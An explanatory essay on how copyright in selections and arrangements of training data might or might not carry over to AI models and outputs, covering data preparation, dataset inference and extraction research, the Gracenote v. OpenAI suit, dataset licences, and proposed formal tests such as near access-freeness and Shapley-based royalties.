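Developers usually remove duplicate text early in data preparation. Google researchers found in 2022 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web dataset, and that models trained on deduplicated data repeated training text about a tenth as often. Many of the editor's sonnets will also be on poetry websites, and software that keeps one copy of each poem may keep the website's copy and delete hers. Quality filters may then drop some of the poems she chose, while the web crawl adds thousands that she rejected.

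Next, software cuts the text into sequences of equal length. A sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about thirteen sonnets. If the anthology was a single file, neighbouring poems stay together in groups of about that size, and the model learns to predict each poem partly from the ones before it. If the poems were separate files, software joins each one to whatever file comes next, which may be unrelated text such as a recipe.

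The developer then shuffles the sequences, which destroys any order that extends beyond a single sequence, and decides how often to draw from each source. It might use poetry twice as often as it occurs in the crawl and forum posts half as often. Any balance the editor struck between storms and calm becomes part of a larger mixture whose proportions the developer chose.

During training, the order of examples within a batch has no effect because the software averages their gradients, but the order of the batches matters because later steps can partly undo earlier ones.

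A finished model can retain some of that order. In 2025 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another. A simple classifier could then predict from the model's internal activity, with about 90% accuracy, whether the model had learned about a given name early or late. After further fine-tuning, the model itself could report the stage correctly about 80% of the time.

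This surprising result shows that training doesn't always erase order. But the researchers trained on the datasets one at a time, whereas developers normally shuffle their data. The order that survived was also a training schedule, which is closer to a method than to an editor's arrangement of poems.

Training is most likely to preserve an arrangement when it lies inside a single memorized work. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in order from its opening words. A model might memorize an anthology in the same way if it appeared on enough websites, and the anthology's editor would then have a claim like Rowling's. A company that assembled a dataset of several billion web pages would have no such claim to their arrangement, because training never repeats the pages in a fixed order often enough for the model to memorize that order.

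### Two meanings of "holistic"

Henderson and Lemley doubt that models learn "holistically". That word could mean learning the general statistics of a whole collection or preserving the collection's selection or arrangement. Models certainly learn general statistics, since every example adjusts the weights and training produces behavior that no single example could have produced.

Suppose 200 of the editor's sonnets are about storms, 150 about calm seas, 100 about fog and 50 about ice. A model trained only on them, and asked repeatedly for a sonnet about the sea, might write about storms roughly 40% of the time. A reader of a few thousand of the model's poems could estimate the proportions in the anthology quite well.

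But another editor could choose 500 completely different sonnets in the same proportions, and a model trained on those would show the same pattern. If the first editor picked her 500 poems from 5,000, identifying her selection would take about 2,340 yes-or-no answers. The four proportions give at most about 24 of those answers, or 1%.

Copyright law has no such measure, and the calculation shows only how little of a selection its statistics contain. The remaining 99% is the choice of poems, which is the part most likely to be original. Henderson and Lemley are therefore right if they mean that models seldom preserve the compiler's choices, but not if they mean that models learn nothing from the collection as a whole.

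### Recovering a dataset's proportions

Outsiders can sometimes work out a dataset's proportions from files that a company publishes with its model. Many language models come with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by byte-pair encoding, in which software starts with single characters, joins the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the joins in order, which ranks the pairs by how common they were in the sample.

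In 2024 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used that ranking to estimate what was in the sample. In a simplified example, suppose that "t" followed by "h" makes up 30 of every 1,000 neighbouring pairs in English text and 10 in computer code. Two spaces in a row make up none in English and 40 in code. If c is the share of code in the sample, the two spaces are the commoner pair when

40c > 30(1 − c) + 10c

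which means that c is greater than ½. If the tokenizer joined the two spaces first, at least half of its sample was therefore code. Every later join adds more inequalities, and a computer searches for the proportions that fit them best.

With this method, the researchers estimated that about 60% of the sample behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code. They estimated that languages other than English made up 39% of the sample for GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral NeMo, a model from the French company Mistral.

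These estimates show that a decision about a whole dataset can measurably affect a product. They would not help a compiler much in court, because a compiler's copyright does not cover proportions. The sample used to train a tokenizer may also differ from the dataset used to train the model. And the estimates come from the tokenizer's merge list, so they do not show that any output contains part of the collection.

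### Detecting a whole collection

Other methods test whether a developer trained a model on a particular collection. In 2021 Pratyush Maini and colleagues did this for image classifiers. They needed only 50 of the training examples to show, with more than 99% confidence, that somebody had built a model from their data.

Language models are harder to test. In 2024 Maini and another group of colleagues found that most tests of whether a model had trained on a single text did no better than guessing when the texts compared were of the same kind. Testing many texts together worked much better, distinguishing parts of the Pile that a model had trained on from parts its developers had held back, with no false positives.

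Testing many passages can reveal an effect of training that is too small to detect in a single passage. Suppose training on a passage lowers the model's loss on it by only 0.05 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical variation between passages. A test that compares one training passage with one held-back passage, and guesses that the one with the lower loss was trained on, will be right about 51.4% of the time. With 10,000 passages of each kind, the difference between the two average losses is about 3.5 times its standard error. If training had no effect, a difference that large would occur about once in 5,000 tries.

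In these results, the collection leaves a detectable trace even though a typical passage does not. In a lawsuit, that trace is evidence of copying in fact. The editor could use it against a rival who denied training on her anthology, provided that she had kept back similar poems for comparison. But she would still have to show that whatever she was suing over contained her selection or arrangement.

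### Models fine-tuned on a thousand chosen examples

Fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set gives a compiler the best chance of showing that a model carries over their selection, because each choice matters more and the set is more likely to have its own copyright. LIMA, a 2023 model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, was an early demonstration of how much a small set can affect a model. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. When the researchers added 30 conversations to the set, the share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

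The researchers wrote many of LIMA's training answers in a consistent style, acknowledging the question before answering it. A trait like that comes from the dataset as a whole and can appear in nearly every output, but it is a matter of general style, which anyone may imitate.

In 2025 researchers used equally small sets to teach mathematical reasoning. To train a model called s1, a Stanford-led group started with about 59,000 questions, each with an AI-generated worked solution, and chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They tested the results on the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students.

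| Fine-tuning set for the same starting model | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 1,000 random examples from the pool | 11 |
| The 1,000 chosen examples | 15 |
| All 59,000 examples | 16 |

The 1,000 chosen examples did almost as well as the whole pool, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the selection. But the gap between the chosen and random sets is only four questions and could easily be due to chance. LIMO, another project from 2025, fine-tuned the same starting model on about 800 chosen examples and reported about 95% on a set of 500 competition problems.

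Even if the choice of questions accounted for all of the improvement, the model's solution to a new problem does not contain that choice. A reader could not work out from the solution which 1,000 questions the Stanford group picked. Training carried over a skill at reasoning through problems, which copyright does not protect.

The same point holds for an even smaller set. Also in 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and is rewarded for correct answers. The model's score on 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%.

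By the leave-one-out measure, the sail problem had a very large influence on every later answer, even answers about prime numbers, which have nothing to do with wind or sails. The training probably brought out abilities that the model already had. Other researchers found that random rewards raised the score of a larger model from the same family by about 21 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.

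Extraction provides a better argument for the compiler. In 2025 Federico Barbero and colleagues prompted open models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The models often produced text that closely resembled examples from their fine-tuning. The researchers then trained a new model on the extracted text, and it achieved a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

This is the one finding here that could defeat Henderson and Lemley's conclusion. Suppose a rival collected tens of thousands of such outputs and ended up with recognisable versions of 900 of LIMA's 1,000 examples. The rival's file would reproduce the selection even though no single output did, just as photocopying an anthology one page at a time still copies the anthology. The rival would not recover the order, but a thousand training examples seldom have a meaningful order.

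Anyone claiming copyright in a dataset's selection and arrangement would need to show that the recovered examples covered most of the set, and a few dozen would not be enough. Ordinary customers who ask a model for help with a letter would have no file of recovered examples, so the claim would not apply to them.

### Gracenote v. OpenAI

A case pending in New York may test whether a claim to a database's structure can extend to a model trained on it. Gracenote, a Nielsen company that sells data about television programmes, films, music and sport, sued OpenAI on 10 March 2026. Law360's *Gracenote Media Services, LLC v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) lists the judge as Judge Stein, who is also hearing the newspapers' and authors' cases.

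Gracenote claims that OpenAI copied its programme descriptions and the "relational framework" that connects its data, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios reported that no earlier major media copyright suit had focused on the structure behind a dataset. The Gracenote Programs Database arranges "millions of program elements" and is maintained by more than 1,000 editors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracenote Accuses OpenAI of Infringing Media Database Copyrights* (2026).

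Gracenote's claim over its descriptions is an ordinary copyright claim and looks strong. Its editors described *Game of Thrones* as a story of "kings and queens, knights and renegades, liars and honest men" fighting over a throne, and Gracenote alleges that ChatGPT gave a user a near-exact copy of that description. TVBEurope reports that the complaint makes similar allegations about *Breaking Bad* and *Saturday Night Live*. If the allegations are true, Gracenote can rely on the copyright in its editors' sentences and does not need to claim copyright in the database's structure.

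The structural claim is much harder to prove. Many links in an entertainment database are facts, such as which actors appeared in a series. A link that depends on an editor's judgment, such as a label for a programme's mood, is a better candidate for protection. Gracenote also alleges that ChatGPT's outputs contain copies of the framework, but a paragraph about one series is weak evidence of that. An output that grouped hundreds of programmes under Gracenote's own identifiers and labels would be much stronger evidence.

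Whether OpenAI copied the structure of Gracenote's data depends largely on how it got the data, which outsiders don't know. If it downloaded Gracenote's records with their links intact, it copied the structure then, regardless of what the model later learned. If it scraped descriptions from the websites of Gracenote's customers, it might have copied many sentences but very little of the structure.

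OpenAI told Axios that it trains on publicly available data and that its training is "grounded in fair use". Gracenote answers that it offered OpenAI a licence many times, and that Google and Samsung have bought one.

Gracenote has registered the whole database with the Copyright Office, so it can ask for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. But the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for these damages. Gracenote might therefore get a single award of at most $150,000 for a million copied descriptions, unless it can show that separately registered versions of the database count as separate works. It would have to prove its actual losses, or OpenAI's profits from the copying, to get much more.

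Gracenote's chief executive announced that the company was also suing for unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that someone has unfairly profited at another's expense (Grusd, 2026, *Protecting the value of our content in the AI era*). That claim will probably fail. Judge Stein had already dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI because the federal Copyright Act overrides it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*).

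No ruling on the structural claim is close. Judge Stein paused the case on 21 April 2026 with both sides' agreement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026). The same day, he paused a suit by Encyclopaedia Britannica until he rules on the summary judgment motions in the other OpenAI cases. The parties in the Britannica suit have 30 days after that ruling to report back. The parties in the other cases finished their written arguments on the motions in November, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

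If Judge Stein rules that training is fair use, Gracenote will have trouble suing over the copying of its database, including its structure, for training. It could still sue over descriptions that ChatGPT repeats.

### Whether a dataset's licence follows the outputs

Many compilers license their datasets with conditions. Under a share-alike licence, anyone who shares an adapted version must offer it on the same terms. A noncommercial licence allows copying only for purposes that are not mainly commercial. Some compilers hope these conditions will also bind models trained on the data, or even the models' outputs.

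A share-alike condition on a dataset is unlikely to extend to a model's outputs or weights. In the current versions of the Creative Commons licences, which are the most widely used, the condition applies only to material adapted "in a manner requiring permission" under the licensor's rights. If an output is not a derivative work of the dataset, the user does not need the compiler's permission, so the condition does not apply. The same is true of the weights, except where they contain recognisable parts of the licensed material.

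Developers seem to assume this. Most large language models are trained on Wikipedia, whose text is under a share-alike licence, yet their developers do not release weights or outputs on share-alike terms. This practice is not a court ruling, but it would be surprising if all those companies were wrong about every output.

The noncommercial condition applies earlier, because it limits copying itself. A company that downloads a dataset licensed for noncommercial use to train a product may infringe as soon as it copies the files, unless fair use or another exception covers the copying. The compiler could sue the company for that copying, but she could not limit its customers to noncommercial use of the letters the chatbot writes for them, because the letters contain nothing of hers.

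A licence on the anthology would also leave each poet's own terms in force. Users often don't know the terms. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for more than 70% of them. Where the sites did state a licence, it was wrong more than half the time.

Under the Open Database License, which the mapping project OpenStreetMap uses, someone who publishes an altered version of the database must share it on the same terms. Someone who uses the database to make a picture, text or recording has made a "Produced Work" and need only include a notice about where the data came from. A printed map of Leeds can therefore be under ordinary copyright even if its maker drew it from OpenStreetMap's data. The licence was written long before chatbots, but the distinction fits them well because most of their outputs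 are more like the printed map than like an altered database.

### Outputs in another company's hands

AI companies face the same problem when a rival trains on their outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. If OpenAI claimed that the outputs derived from its own dataset, the claim would fail for the same reasons as the sonnet editor's. OpenAI had also largely given up that claim in advance. In the 2024 terms that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI assigned to users all its rights in outputs, "if any", and Google disclaimed any rights in what people generate with its open model Gemma.

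Anthropic assigned its rights in outputs to users only if they complied with its terms, so a user who broke the terms might not get those rights. That would matter only if Anthropic had any rights in the outputs, which Henderson and Lemley doubt.

That leaves contract law. Henderson and Lemley write that most US courts will enforce a website's terms if users had reasonable notice of them, and many AI companies now ask users to accept terms before they start. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer publishes 50,000 of a chatbot's answers on a website and a rival trains on them, the company may have a claim against the customer, but the rival never agreed to the terms.

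A federal court in California reached a similar result in 2024 in Meta's lawsuit against Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram. The court held that Meta's terms did not cover Bright Data's collection of public pages without logging in.

Even a claim against the customer may fail. Federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, which is why Ziff Davis lost its unjust enrichment claim. Courts have treated contracts more leniently since 1996, when the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. Henderson and Lemley think some courts, particularly in the Second and Sixth Circuits, have become more willing to strike down contracts that forbid copying material copyright doesn't protect. They also doubt that courts will enforce terms that simply ban competition.

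Weights are no easier to control. Companies that publish weights attach licences, but people often re-upload the models with the terms changed or missing. After Llama's weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted them, then gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a person who downloads a leaked copy has no contract with Meta and no copyright to respect.

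| Source of the restriction | The company that trains on the data | A customer of that company | A stranger who finds an output online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in one training example | Applies to copying the example, subject to fair use | Applies if the output reproduces protected expression | Applies if the output reproduces protected expression |
| Copyright in the dataset's selection | Applies to copying most of the selection, subject to fair use | Almost never applies | Almost never applies |
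| Share-alike or noncommercial dataset licence | Applies where the company needs permission | Applies only if the output adapts protected material | Applies only if the output adapts protected material |
| The model's terms of use | Not relevant | May apply as a contract | Does not apply |

Training on a model's outputs can be detectable even where rights in those outputs don't extend to the new model. Some companies can watermark text by making a model slightly favour certain tokens in a secret pattern. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned other models on watermarked text and found traces of the pattern in them, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. A company could use such traces as evidence that a customer who had accepted its terms then trained a competing model on its answers.

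Influence can also pass from one model to another without any recognisable text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned them. They then trained a second model, built from the same starting weights, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

A developer could therefore show that its dataset had shaped a rival's model and still have no copyright claim, because copyright doesn't protect a trait such as a liking for owls. It would have a claim if the rival's training file contained examples that the developer's staff had written. If the rival's chatbot reproduced 200 of those examples nearly word for word, the developer could sue over those 200, as any other author could.

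## Other tests proposed for outputs and training data

Computer scientists have proposed several mathematical tests for how a model's output relates to the works in its training data. Some compare the model with one trained without a given work, one compares two texts directly, and one divides money according to each work's influence. None of these tests is law, and their results sometimes conflict with the law.

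Suppose a bestselling novel, "The Tide Table", opens with a 75-word paragraph about a hotel keeper who lays a place at dinner for the sea, leaves the front door open all night and counts the wet chairs in the morning. The paragraph appears in 400 documents in a company's training dataset: the novel and 399 reviews, study guides and quotation pages. A user who has never read the novel asks the company's model for the opening of a story set in a seaside hotel, and the model writes the same paragraph with 15 words changed.

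Under the ordinary legal test, the novelist has a strong claim, because the company had copies of the paragraph and the output repeats 60 words of the best-known passage in her book.

### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a test called near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work, they imagine a "safe" model whose developer trained it without that work. The real model satisfies the test at level k if, for every work, every prompt x and every output y,

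p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x)

Here p is the real model's probability of producing y, and k is a number of bits. The same limit applies to the total probability of all outputs that are too similar to the work. Vyas and colleagues don't fix a value for k, because the amount of copying that matters differs between a poem and a photograph.

Suppose the real model has a 10% chance of answering the user's prompt with a close copy of the hotel paragraph, while a model trained without the paragraph has a chance of 10⁻³⁰. If k is 20, then 2ᵏ is about a million, so the real model's chance must be no more than about 10⁻²⁴. The real model fails, and would pass only if k were at least about 96.3.

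This agrees with the legal test, but only because the safe model was trained on none of the 400 documents. If the company removes just the novel and retrains, the new model will still learn the paragraph from the other 399 documents. Its chance of producing a close copy might be 9%, and the real model would then pass with a k of only 0.15. Vyas and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest grouping documents by content or author, so that all documents containing the same copyrighted material are in one group.

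Training a separate safe model for every work would be impossibly expensive, so they use two. They split the dataset so that each work is in only one half, and train one model on each. For any work, the model that did not see it is the safe one. The developer then builds a combined model that takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In their simplest example, each half-model has memorized one work and produces it half the time:

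| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the first half | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work in the second half | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never produces either work. It produces everything else at most twice as often as each half-model does, so k is 1. If up to 400 documents contain copies of a work and nobody has grouped them, the same guarantee requires splitting the training data into 401 parts, so that at least one part is certain to have no copy.

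Vyas and colleagues tried a variant of this method on a small image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, with each picture's copies in a different half of the data. A filter rejected any output whose probability under the full model was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times its probability under one of the half-models. It rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 pictures that got through matched the added ones. They estimated that a safe model's chance of producing one particular picture exactly was about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so an exact copy would remain very unlikely even if it became 2⁵⁰⁰ times more likely. This estimate does not cover pictures that are merely similar.

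They also combined two small language models, and the combination predicted text slightly better than either model alone. The average k was about 0.23 bits per token for the larger pair, or 23 bits over a 100-token paragraph. That would raise a chance of 10⁻³⁰ to about 10⁻²³, which is still negligible. However, some prompts could have a k much higher than the average.

### How a model can pass and still copy

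In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data word for word. The proofs use deliberately extreme models.

Suppose two models are each trained on half of the data and store every work they see under a description of its ideas. A combined model takes the smaller of their two probabilities for each output, then rescales. A user asks for a hotel keeper who treats the sea as a dinner guest, and only the first half of the data contains such a paragraph. The first model returns that paragraph every time, while the second gives it a probability of 10⁻³⁰, as it might any other paragraph. The smaller probability is 10⁻³⁰ for this paragraph and zero for everything else, so after rescaling the combined model returns the paragraph every time.

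The theorem behind the method still holds, because it allows k to vary with the prompt, and for this prompt k is about 100. But with k that large, the guarantee gives the novelist no protection on the prompt where it is needed.

Cohen's other proof uses a fixed k and many prompts. A model can release up to k bits of its training data in each answer without exceeding the limit. A 100-token paragraph takes about 3,200 bits as plain text, so if k is 20, a user could collect it in 160 answers.

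Neither model resembles a commercial product, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in practice. There is some experimental evidence against it, from tests on image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that Cohen describes. When the prompt was a picture's original caption, the chance of a copy was 0.40% for one attempt and 13.64% when they kept the best of many attempts. With specially written prompts, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. The tests used a modified filtering method, so they don't settle how well the original works.

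Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object to near access-freeness on legal grounds, because a person who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness would fail as a defence in court. If the model was trained on the novel, the company had access to it, whatever a model trained without it might have produced. The method can still help a developer make infringing outputs rare.

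### Blameless users in a clean room

Cohen's own proposal concerns the model's user. Cohen thinks it can be unjust to hold users liable for unknowingly copying text that a chatbot supplies when they have no reliable way to check it.

The proposal is based on a practice in reverse engineering. A company that wants to build a compatible product may give its engineers a description of a rival's product but not the product itself. If the engineers work in this "clean room" and have no prior knowledge of the rival's code, any similarity results from independent creation.

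Cohen imagines the same user working in a "clean room", with a model whose developer removed the novel and everything that stems from it. The user is blameless at level β if the chance of producing something substantially similar to the novel there is at most β, and the same limit holds for every other copyrighted work. A training method passes at level κ if, with the real model, every blameless user's chance of copying any copyrighted work is at most κ.

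The user in the hotel example would almost never have written the paragraph in the clean room but has a 10% chance of getting it from the real model. The training method therefore fails at any κ below 10%, and the user is not to blame, though a court might still hold the user liable. If the user had instead pasted in the novel's opening and asked for light edits, the clean-room model would have copied it too, and the user would be to blame.

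Cohen proves that one kind of training gives this protection. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The dataset must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it stems from any copyrighted work. The training then passes whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset gives access to.

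Cohen's example has ε = 5 and N = 200,000. If δ is negligible, the user's risk is about 30 million times β. A wedding guest who accepts a 10% risk of copying in a toast needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and a famous novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which are too large to satisfy the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee is enough for the wedding guest only near the low end of that range and falls far short of what the novelist needs.

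The guarantee doesn't cover the hotel paragraph because 400 items in the dataset stem from the novel. Applying the privacy limit 400 times would allow a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively no limit. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch, but thinks building one with tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning would be feasible, though expensive.

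Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by books they have read, except that most of us do so every day.

The most practical part of the proposal would make the company cover a user's liability if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could check by searching the dataset. If the dataset contained 400 copies, for example, the company would pay. Many companies already offer to cover customers' copyright costs, but with exceptions that are harder to judge. OpenAI's terms in June 2025, for instance, excluded outputs that the customer had modified.

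### Crediting the examples that mattered

*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) starts from the familiar scholarly rule that anyone who doesn't credit an earlier work should have been able to produce the same result without it. Under its definition, a learning program produces a result and a list of credited training examples. The program fails if leaving out an uncredited example would change the probabilities of its results by more than a set amount, again a factor of e^ε plus δ.

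A stable compression scheme satisfies this exactly. The program can rebuild its result from a small part of the data, so removing any or all of the rest does not change the result. The paper's example is the support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by drawing the boundary as far as possible from both. Suppose one group is at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the other is at 7, 9 and 12. The boundary is at 5, midway between 3 and 7. Removing 12 leaves it at 5, but removing 3 moves it to 4.5 and removing 7 moves it to 6. The program therefore credits only 3 and 7.

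The strict and looser versions treat the 400 copies of the hotel paragraph differently. If ε is 0.1, the looser version lets each uncredited copy raise the chance of some output by about 10%. Together, 400 copies could raise it about 2 × 10¹⁷ times without any of them earning a credit. Stable compression prevents this because it doesn't let any group of uncredited examples affect the output. It would credit at least one copy, but that copy could come from a quotation website instead of the novel.

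Whether a copier credits the author also has little to do with infringement. A Creative Commons attribution licence allows copying if the copier names the author, but without such a licence, naming the novelist would not excuse the company. Livni and colleagues say that attribution is only part of copyright.

The main theorem is encouraging but applies only to sorting examples into two classes. A program can learn such a task while crediting a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from a thousand examples to a million would roughly double the number credited. The theorem does not establish that a language model could do the same.

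### Measuring similarity in bits

*Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) ignores training and compares the disputed work with the original. The plaintiff writes the shortest computer program that produces the disputed work with the original available to it. The defendant writes the shortest one that does so without access to the original's protected parts. Each program's total is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the similarity score is the defendant's total minus the plaintiff's.

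Both programs can use the unprotected parts of each work and any background material both sides accept, such as public-domain books, without that material counting toward the score. The score is therefore meant to count only the expression that the defendant did not have to invent himself.

At Claude Shannon's estimate of 11.8 bits per English word, the defendant needs about 890 bits to write out the 75-word paragraph. The plaintiff's program can copy it from the novel with about 390 bits, made up of about 17 to find the place in a 100,000-word book, perhaps 100 for the copying instructions, and 18 for each of the 15 changed words. The score is the difference, roughly 500 bits, ignoring running time and whatever the free material saves. A paragraph that shared only the idea of a haunted seaside hotel would score close to zero, because the novel would save the plaintiff's program almost no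 bits.

This measure works well for the popular novel because the score doesn't depend on whether the training data held one copy or 400. But the score doesn't show how the similarity arose. Two identical poems written independently would score as high as a plagiarized copy, so the plaintiff would still have to prove copying in fact.

The method also handles ideas that can be expressed in only a few sensible ways. If a contest rule has eight reasonable wordings, the defendant's program can list all eight and pick one using three bits, plus the short code for the list. Copying one of those wordings therefore produces a low score.

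Scheffler and colleagues leave the line between ideas and expression to the court, which decides what material is free to use before anyone counts bits. So the objection in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) that their approach overlooks this line is not quite fair. But drawing it is usually the hardest part of a case. In analyzing *Computer Associates v. Altai*, for example, Scheffler and colleagues adopt the court's finding that the protected parts of the two programs were dissimilar, and the low score follows almost automatically.

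They set no score at which similarity becomes infringement. The copyright owner lost on the modelled question in all six disputes they work through in detail, so these examples give little guidance on where to set one. There is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest possible, so the score would also depend partly on the skill of each side's programmers.

### Paying by share of influence

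*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contract instead of a test for infringement. AI companies would train on copyrighted work by agreement and share the revenue from each output with the copyright owners. Each owner's share would be based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort.

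They value a group of owners by how likely a model trained on that group's works would be to produce the output:

v(S) = log [ probability after training on S / probability after training on public-domain work only ]

An owner's Shapley value is the amount v rises when she joins the group, averaged over every order in which the owners could join. Her royalty share is her value divided by the sum of all the owners' values, with negative values counted as zero.

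Suppose only the novelist and one quotation website supply copies of the hotel paragraph, and a second copy has no further effect on the model. Training on either copy raises the paragraph's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10%, or by 96 bits. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the leave-one-out method would pay neither owner. Under the Shapley method, whoever joins first adds 96 bits and the other adds none. Averaged over the two possible orders, each adds 48 bits and gets half the money, although the website wrote none of the paragraph.

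The website could then register a second copy under another name, which would cut the novelist's share from a half to a third because identical contributors get equal shares. With 400 separate contributors, she would get 0.25%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that owners could manipulate the shares by copying their data, and leave the problem to later work. A company could credit all the copies to the novelist, but it would first have to trace who owned every quotation in its dataset.

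Their experiments show another difference from copyright, which doesn't cover style. They fine-tuned an image generator on different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the painter whose style an output resembled got the largest share. When they asked a similar model, whose copyrighted data covered four brands, for logos of other brands, the four owners got nearly equal shares. A rule that divides a fixed sum among owners has to pay it out even if none of their work has much to do with the output.

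Calculating exact shares requires training a separate model on every combination of owners' data, which means 16 models for four owners and more than a million for 20. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to suit a handful of large owners, and suggest calculating shares for a sample of outputs. A music publisher could sign such a contract more easily than a writer with one short story.

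### Where the verdicts part from the law

The hotel paragraph is a clear case in law. The proposals differ more when an output only imitates the novel's style, or when a model writes the paragraph without having seen it in any form.

| Test | Close copy after 400 appearances in training | Same style, new wording | Chance match by a model that never saw the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legal test | Strong claim | No claim | No claim, because nobody copied |
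| Near access-freeness, all copies removed | Fails | Can fail | Passes |
| Near access-freeness, one copy removed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Clean-room definition | Fails, and the user is blameless | Passes | Passes if the match was unlikely enough |
| Stable compression | Credits at least one copy | May credit the novel | No credit |
| Similarity in bits | High score | Low score | High score |
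| Shapley shares | Pays whoever supplied copies | May pay the novelist | Pays the novelist nothing |

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that tests based on a model's sensitivity to single examples are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. The tests are too strict because the law lets later authors use ideas, facts and methods, and sometimes protected expression, as in a parody that counts as fair use. For example, a model that learned a bookkeeping method from one textbook would be sensitive to that textbook without infringing its copyright.

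The same tests are too lenient because an author's expression can reach a model through other people's works. Their example is Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, which Andy Warhol used as a reference for one authorised illustration and then for many unauthorised portraits. If a developer trained a model on the portraits but not the photograph, removing the photograph would change nothing, yet an output could still copy Goldsmith's expression. The 399 documents that quote "The Tide Table" raise the same problem.

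Cohen agrees with both points but calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man. A developer wants a guarantee that is sufficient to prevent infringement. An overly strict guarantee rules out some useful outputs but does no legal harm, while an overly lenient one would fail to prevent infringement, which is why the clean-room definition removes everything that stems from a work. This reasoning suits a company choosing how to train a model but not a judge, who can't hold a company liable just because it failed an overly strict test.

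Near access-freeness is difficult to relax. Suppose a developer wants to allow parodies of "The Tide Table", and so trains the safe model for that novel on it. The combined model must also satisfy the inequality for every other work in the dataset. The safe model for some unrelated poem may not have been trained on the novel, and may give the parody a probability of 10⁻¹². With k at 10, the combined model could not give the parody more than about 10⁻⁹, although the parody takes nothing from the poem. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that every safe model would have to treat the novel in the same way.

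They would rather use such methods to help judges than to replace them. A program could measure how common each element of a work is across a large collection, since common elements are less likely to be original. Popular books would need special care because other writers quote them. For example, the image of the hotel keeper counting wet chairs appears in 400 documents, so a simple count would make it look like a cliché, although one novelist invented it and everyone else was quoting her.
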